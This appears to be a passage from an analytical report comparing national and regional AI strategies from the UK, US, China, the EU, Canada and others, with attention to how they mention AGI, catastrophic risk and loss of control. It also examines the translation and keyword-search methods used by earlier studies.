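Only Brazil, Mexico and Peru would remain from Latin America. Suppose four of the region's nine strategies mention loss of control. If the three remaining countries were chosen at random, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none of their strategies mentioned it. If only two of the nine mention it, the chance would rise to 42 per cent. Finding no mentions in the three strategies would therefore be weak evidence about the region.

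Faveri and Bhasin compare EU member states with the European Commission but make no separate claim about Latin America. The seven EU countries marked non-English (Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Romania and Slovenia) are all in central or south-eastern Europe or the eastern Mediterranean. The study's findings about "member states" may therefore describe western and northern Europe better than the rest of the EU. The African comparison loses more countries to inaccessible strategies than to language.

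Leaving out languages also affects worldwide claims. If a study of the 63 remaining countries found no mention of existential risk, up to 20 of the 83 countries with accessible strategies, or 24 per cent, could still mention it. There's no particular reason to expect this extreme case, but the study could not rule it out, because nobody would have read those 20 countries' strategies.

Whether a strategy enters an English corpus depends partly on foreign interest in the country, as well as on the language its government writes in. The appendix marks Taiwan's strategy as Mandarin Chinese but gives no language for China's, presumably because English translations were easy to find. DigiChina published one less than two weeks after the Chinese government released the plan. A study is therefore more likely to include the strategies of the great powers than those of Costa Rica or Nepal.

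### Comparing the remedies

**Official English versions** use wording that a government has approved, so if a ministry translates *seguridad* as "safety", a researcher can at least attribute the choice to the ministry. But governments often write these versions for investors and diplomats, and may shorten them or fail to update them. Before relying on one, a researcher should compare its date and length with those of the original.

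Machine translation would remove most of the need to exclude strategies because of their language. A current language model could translate twenty of them in an afternoon. But some terms could be translated as either "safety" or "security", and the model might translate them differently in different chapters. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing one English translation for each important term and having the model print the original in brackets, as CSET's translators do with some terms in the interview with Zhu.

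Even a very accurate translation can mistranslate a rarely mentioned subject. If 99.9 per cent of the words in a translated 20,000-word strategy are right, about twenty are wrong. Those errors would barely affect a topic model, but if they include the only reference to AGI, a study searching for AGI will wrongly record that the strategy doesn't mention it. It is therefore more useful to know how a translation renders a short list of sensitive terms than to know its average quality.

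A bilingual edition makes such terms easy to check. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* puts an AI translation beside the complete Chinese text, so a reader can find 通用人工智能 and see how the model translated it. A researcher can also compare a second translation, such as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and look more closely at the original where the two use different words. These checks would have exposed both problems with the 2017 plan, on AGI and on safety.

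With native-language term lists, researchers can search strategies without translating them first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* used the same set of terms everywhere but applied them in the language of each source. It also recorded every provision in both the original language and English, so that a later reader could dispute a translation. The study includes Chile, Switzerland and Taiwan, three of the twenty countries whose strategies Faveri and Bhasin mark as non-English. But a literal translation of an English term may not be the term officials use, so a fluent reader has to build the list from real documents.

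Schwab and colleagues had no fluent reader for Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean. For these languages they used AI-assisted translation into English, then checked it by translating the English back into the original language. Experts resolved any differences. Each AI-assisted record also had a confidence rating, and two researchers had to validate any record rated low. No records were rated low at publication, though Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may remain.

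A round-trip check is good at catching omissions and plain mistakes. Translating DigiChina's "data models" back into Chinese would give 数据模型, while the original has 数学模型, so the error would be obvious. The check would also catch the missing "controllable" in the Foundation's version.

Back-translation can't detect a wrong choice between two English terms that share one translation. Whether the translator renders 安全 as "security" or "safety", translating the English back into Chinese can give 安全. "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" can also both return as 通用人工智能, and in German "safety" and "security" both return as *Sicherheit*. For these words, someone fluent in the original language has to read the surrounding passage. If the meaning is still unclear, the researcher can publish the count under both translations.

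## What the strategies say when read directly

Reading the strategies is the simplest check on the studies, because a person can recognise a warning in any wording and see what surrounds it. This comparison of ten texts from five regions uses three labels for each subject. A government *names* a subject if it uses the usual term, and *describes* it if it covers the subject in other words. The subject is *absent* if a full reading finds neither. Two British texts, an American one and a Chinese one can be labelled from their own wording. For the other six, the evidence comes from announcements, press commentary and other studies. This evidence often does not show whether a subject is covered, in which case the entry is *unresolved* rather than absent.

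### The UK's sentence on AGI

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* came out in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. On page 60, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for the UK and the world. "Non-aligned" means the AI would not pursue what people want.

At least four other sentences in the strategy mention AGI, all on pages 17 and 18. The government concedes that AGI may seem like science fiction, but says concern about AI safety is not limited to the fringes of the field. It takes the "firm stance" that the country must watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a peaceful direction. It also refers to "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". A search for "AGI" would find these four sentences but miss the one on page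 60, which spells the term out.

The same pages contain a good deal of scepticism. The government notes that AI researchers have promised breakthroughs "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, and it prioritises the economic and social effects of systems that already exist. It expects AI to change society long before any system "wakes up". Selective quotation could make the government seem either alarmed or dismissive, so a fair summary has to include both sides.

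The government also names catastrophic risk in one of its actions, which is to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". An earlier summary of the action uses "mitigate" instead of "anticipate and prevent", and lists it among the long-term actions, for the "next 12 months and beyond". The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy team, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments. These actions go beyond a warning, but they are mostly plans to study the problem, with no test that a developer must pass and no limit on what anyone may build.

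The phrase "existential risk" appears in the web address of a magazine article that the government cites to show that concern about AI is not a fringe view. A search that treats hyphens as spaces would count this as a mention, even though the words come from the article's headline, not the government.

The strategy also comes close to describing loss of control. Besides "non-human-aligned systems", the government mentions "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which it distinguishes from the danger of bad actors using AI. But an AI system could have the wrong goals and still be easy to switch off, so a coder with a strict definition of loss of control could reasonably leave these passages out, while one with a broader definition would include them.

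The two passages on long-term risk total roughly 600 words, which is very little in a document of over 60 pages about skills, data, investment and regulation. Promotion, the priority that the study of 31 strategies assigned to the UK, therefore fairly describes most of the text, but it leaves out these two passages.

### The claim that no country mentions AGI

Britain's 2021 strategy disproves the claim that no country addresses AGI in its official AI documents. A narrower claim about the documents in the Athens study could still be true, because Koundouri and colleagues did not include that strategy. The British texts they listed were an action plan from January 2025 and a House of Lords bill. The action plan does not mention AGI, so their result is correct for that document.

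The mistake is to treat those documents as representative of the country. If the corpus had included the UK's 2021 strategy, at least one of the eleven countries would have had a clear mention of AGI. Counting Russia's definition of strong AI would make it two.

The 2025 plan also suggests that the study's British word counts may include text the appendix doesn't list. The plan has around 9,000 words and uses "risk" about nine times, but the study's percentages imply about 300 uses. Unless the count is wrong, readers would have to identify the extra text before relying on the statement that the British material never mentions AGI.

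### The UK's plan of 2025

The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) does not mention AGI, existential risk, catastrophic risk or loss of control. It is officially an independent report, which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills, public services and support for British AI companies.

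The plan uses the word "risk" only a few times. One is in a warning that the UK "risks falling behind" the US and China. Two more are in a sentence arguing that investing too little in AI is more dangerous than investing too much. Clifford also writes that the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but doesn't specify them.

Some passages come close to describing AGI. Clifford writes that AI systems are "increasingly matching or surpassing humans across a range of tasks" and expects systems that can reason, plan and act towards an objective. A search by meaning would probably return both passages. Neither describes AI that is as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, so "absent" is the better label for AGI, though another coder might disagree.

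The plan also supports the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Clifford recommends expanding its research and asks the government to clarify how it will regulate the most capable models. A study would therefore record a strong commitment in 2025 if it counted safety institutions, but nothing if it counted mentions of AGI.

The UK Government published its response to Clifford's plan on the same day, as a separate paper with a foreword by the prime minister. A corpus limited to statements of government policy would include the response but not the plan, while one open to any plan presented to Parliament would include both. Koundouri and colleagues listed only the plan.

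### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

The stated purpose of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, dated 23 July 2025, is to win a race for global dominance in AI. The plan does not mention AGI or existential risk, or use the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control". A commentary in Insurance Journal (2025) criticised it for not dealing with how AGI and superintelligence would make AI systems even harder to understand.

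But the plan describes several very large risks. The White House warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It abbreviates these weapon types as "CBRNE", which a whole-word search for "CBRN" would miss. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to work with developers to evaluate the most capable systems for these risks. It argues that because American models lead the world, their risks are a preview of what rival countries will soon have.

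The measures on biology are more specific. The White House recommends that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers, and it wants this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also wants suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. These measures against CBRN uplift are more concrete than anything the UK's 2021 strategy contains on AGI. Ranking the two governments by their use of the word "catastrophic" would put the UK first, even though the US proposes to do more about a particular catastrophe.

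A short passage also covers what could happen when AI fails. The White House wants the government to be ready to limit the damage to "critical services or infrastructure". That could mean the collapse of a power grid or a few hours without a payment system, and only the more severe cases fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

Whether a passage counts as mentioning loss of control depends on a judgement about motive. The White House admits that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of advanced AI systems and often can't explain their outputs. It proposes research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness, with the stated aim of making AI predictable enough for defence and other uses "where lives are at stake". Such research could help people keep control of a system that resists them, but the White House never describes that situation,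 so the passage is a narrow description at most. A search for "control" would find the research programme among many more hits about export controls on computer chips.

A full-text search can miss relevant passages if the copy is incomplete. In the introduction to its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". AGORA's plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), omits the introduction, so someone who searched only that copy would miss the plan's most general statement about unknown risks. AGORA's short summary of the plan mentions biosecurity and national security assessments, but not weapons.

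Three days after the American plan, China released the thirteen-point *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) at a conference in Shanghai. It calls on all countries, companies and international organisations to act. It proposes rules for the world instead of setting goals for China, so it isn't a national AI strategy. China's national texts, which contain the disputed term that can mean AGI, are separate evidence.

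The English translation of the plan doesn't mention AGI, existential risk, catastrophic risk or loss of control. Its phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" is too vague to count as a description of catastrophe, because a government could use it about unemployment or fraud. The plan's references to controllability are better evidence. The opening paragraph lists it twice among the aims of AI governance, once beside "safety" and once beside "security". But the plan doesn't explain who should be able to control what, so this is also a weak description of catastrophe.

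One of the thirteen points, on what the translation calls "security governance", proposes risk testing, different levels of oversight for different kinds of AI, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. All of these would be useful if an AI system escaped human control, but also after an ordinary data leak. Most of the other points concern infrastructure, data, standards, energy and help for developing countries.

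### Evidence on the other six texts

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. The plan covers 27 countries and is a communication to the EU's other institutions, not a law or a national strategy. TechBriefly's *EU AI plan hype data centers and concerns* (2025) lists the plan's main elements as computing infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and a single market. It also criticizes the Commission for accepting the "hype" around AGI and "frontier models", terms that it attributes to AI companies.

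The article's complaint suggests that the plan names AGI, though it could be about the Commission's thinking in general. If the term does appear, it is probably as a reason to build more computing power, and a term count would not distinguish that use from the UK's warning. The complaint doesn't show whether the plan mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

The Government of Canada published its newest strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in June 2026. The first of its six pillars is "Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding Democracy". In the Prime Minister's launch announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government promises new legislation to protect people from "the risks and harms of AI", then mentions personal information and deepfakes. These examples suggest a focus on present harms, but "risks and harms" could also cover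 a loss of control, and the government also promises in the strategy to expand Canada's AI safety institute.

Coders found nine challenges in Canada's strategy, none of them catastrophic. The strategy is therefore unlikely to have a whole chapter on catastrophe, but it could still have a sentence about it, so all three subjects remain unresolved for Canada.

Singapore's 2023 strategy commits the government to testing the most advanced models itself. A government might do this because it fears losing control of them, or because it worries about false answers or cyberattacks. The commitment alone doesn't show which of these concerns the strategy mentions.

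India's 2025 guidelines are a partial exception, because an official summary of them mentions loss of control. The summary doesn't show whether the guidelines cover the other two subjects.

The African Union's 2024 strategy is written for its 55 member states. Koundouri and colleagues included it in their corpus twice, under its own heading and among South Africa's documents, and reported no use of the term AGI in any text. This is some evidence that the strategy doesn't discuss AGI, but they also missed the term "strong AI" in Russia's strategy, so they could have missed a different term here. A search for their ten keywords can't show whether the strategy covers the other two subjects.

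Chile's 2021 national AI policy is a useful case for Latin America because researchers have searched Chilean documents in Spanish. The policy doesn't appear in the twenty-jurisdiction study, which suggests that it has no provision on loss of control, but it may still mention any of the three subjects.

### Results by region

| Region | Text, date and type | AGI | Existential or catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Evidence |
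|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | UK, September 2021, national strategy | Named | Catastrophic risk named; "existential risk" in a cited link | Described, through misalignment | Text |
| Europe | UK, January 2025, independent report to government | Absent | Absent | Absent | Text |
| Europe | EU, April 2025, Commission communication | Probably named | Unresolved | Unresolved | Press commentary |
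| North America | US, July 2025, national plan | Absent | Described: weapons, failure of vital services | Described narrowly, as research on control | Text |
| North America | Canada, June 2026, national strategy | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Announcement, outline, other studies |
| Asia | China, July 2025, proposal for global governance | Absent | Absent; "unprecedented risks" is too vague | Described weakly, as "controllability" | English translation |
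| Asia | Singapore, 2023, national strategy | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Another study |
| Asia | India, November 2025, governance guidelines | Unresolved | Unresolved | Named | Official summary |
| Africa | African Union, 2024, continental strategy | Absent, by one study's account | Unresolved | Unresolved | Another study |
| Latin America | Chile, 2021, national policy | Unresolved | Unresolved | Probably no provision; a mention is possible | Another study |

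One text does not represent a region. The African Union's strategy doesn't show what Kenya or Egypt wrote, nor does Chile's policy show what Brazil wrote. One text may not even represent a country, as the UK's two rows show. A researcher who chose the UK's 2021 strategy would record mentions of all three subjects, while one who chose its 2025 plan would record none. That difference is at least as large as the difference between any two countries in the table with results from their own texts.

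The unresolved entries also limit comparisons between regions. They are most common for Africa, Latin America and the smaller Asian countries, and Canada has three. If a researcher entered them as zeros, Europe and the US would appear to be the only places where governments discuss catastrophic risk. That pattern would come from differences in the evidence available for each text, and it might disappear if someone read all ten in full.

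The four texts whose results come from their own wording also provide a small test of word searches. A search for "AGI", "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control" would find the UK's 2021 strategy but neither the American nor the Chinese plan, although all three at least describe one of these subjects. If any such description counts, which is a generous standard, the search catches one relevant document in three. Three documents are far too few to estimate *r*, and the Chinese case is debatable, but the misses are of the kind predicted in earlier sections, because the governments described a danger in their own vocabulary.

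### Whether mentions follow the date or the developers

The British government named AGI in 2021, but Clifford left it out in 2025, when AI was much more capable. This is evidence against the idea that governments mention catastrophic risks more as AI improves.

The American texts changed in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that could evade human control through deception. In its 2025 plan, the White House celebrates rescinding that order, and the plan's passage on control is mostly about reliability. Each country elected a new government between its two texts, so politics may explain the changes better than the passing of time.

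India's 2025 guidelines name loss of control, and the Commission's plan of the same year probably names AGI. This is some evidence of a rise in such mentions, but the table has no earlier text from India or the EU for comparison. The British case is also compatible with Faveri and Bhasin's finding that newer strategies give more weight to safety frameworks. Britain's 2025 plan has more on safety institutions than its 2021 predecessor, which predates the AI Safety Institute, but less on the dangers that the institute studies.

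The presence of frontier developers doesn't explain the pattern any better. The US and China have such companies, but neither country's July 2025 plan mentions AGI. India has none by the twenty-jurisdiction study's threshold, but mentions loss of control. The UK is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. The UK's 2021 strategy, which praises DeepMind's work at length, would appear to support the theory if the UK counts as a host of frontier developers, and to contradict it if not.

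Whether a country has its own AI developers may affect which kinds of danger its government writes about. The White House can propose testing American models with the companies that make them, and it cites those models' abilities to warn about foreign models. A government without such companies might focus on how people use imported systems, though Singapore's commitment to test frontier models suggests that this isn't a firm rule.

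### Purpose, and concerns stated in other documents

Each document's purpose better explains the four readings. The UK's 2021 ten-year strategy had a chapter on governance, and officials included a section on long-term safety there. Clifford's task in 2025 was to find economic opportunities. The American plan is about winning a race, and it warns of risks where they affect security. The Chinese plan appeals for international cooperation, so officials had reason to choose language that many governments could accept.

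British documents test this explanation best because they come from one country but differ in purpose. A separate UK Government paper on the future of advanced AI discusses whether or when AGI might arrive and presents five scenarios for 2030. It also states that a model could be disruptive or dangerous without being an AGI, because the risk depends on what the model can do and how people use it. This distinction matters for any search. In December 2025, eleven months after Clifford's plan, a minister told the House of Lords that the possibility of AGI must be taken seriously. The same party was in government on both dates, so it is unlikely that the plan left out AGI because ministers had dismissed the idea.

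Clifford was one of the prime minister's representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk well when he wrote a plan that doesn't mention them.

At that summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and refers to problems of control. Its supporters included the UK, the US, China, Canada, India, Singapore, Chile and the EU, which are all the governments in the table except the African Union. Three African Union members, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, also supported it. Of the four texts for which a direct reading gives a clear answer, only the UK's 2021 strategy, published two years before the summit, uses the word "catastrophic". The other three, all from 2025, do not.

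A researcher could therefore record concern about catastrophe in all these countries based on one declaration, but in very few of them based on their plans. The declaration is weaker evidence about any single government, because diplomats negotiated one text for all of them and signing it required little of them. It also records positions at only one time. For example, the Biden administration signed it for the US, but the next administration issued the 2025 plan.

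China has stated more specific concerns in technical documents. Its national standards committee's warning about models that copy or modify themselves describes loss of control much more clearly than the global plan does. The EU's most detailed treatment is in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A study limited to strategies would miss both documents, even if its coders made no mistakes.

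A strategy's purpose only partly excuses leaving a risk out. Governments choose which documents to commission, and one that feared losing control of AI could have asked for a plan about that instead of growth. A strategy also guides spending and sets priorities for ministries, which a declaration or a minister's written answer may not do. If a government acknowledges a catastrophic risk at a summit but gives no ministry a related task, the omission from its strategy still matters. In the British case, the institute's work continued and Clifford recommended more money for it, so the government was still studying the risk despite the omission.
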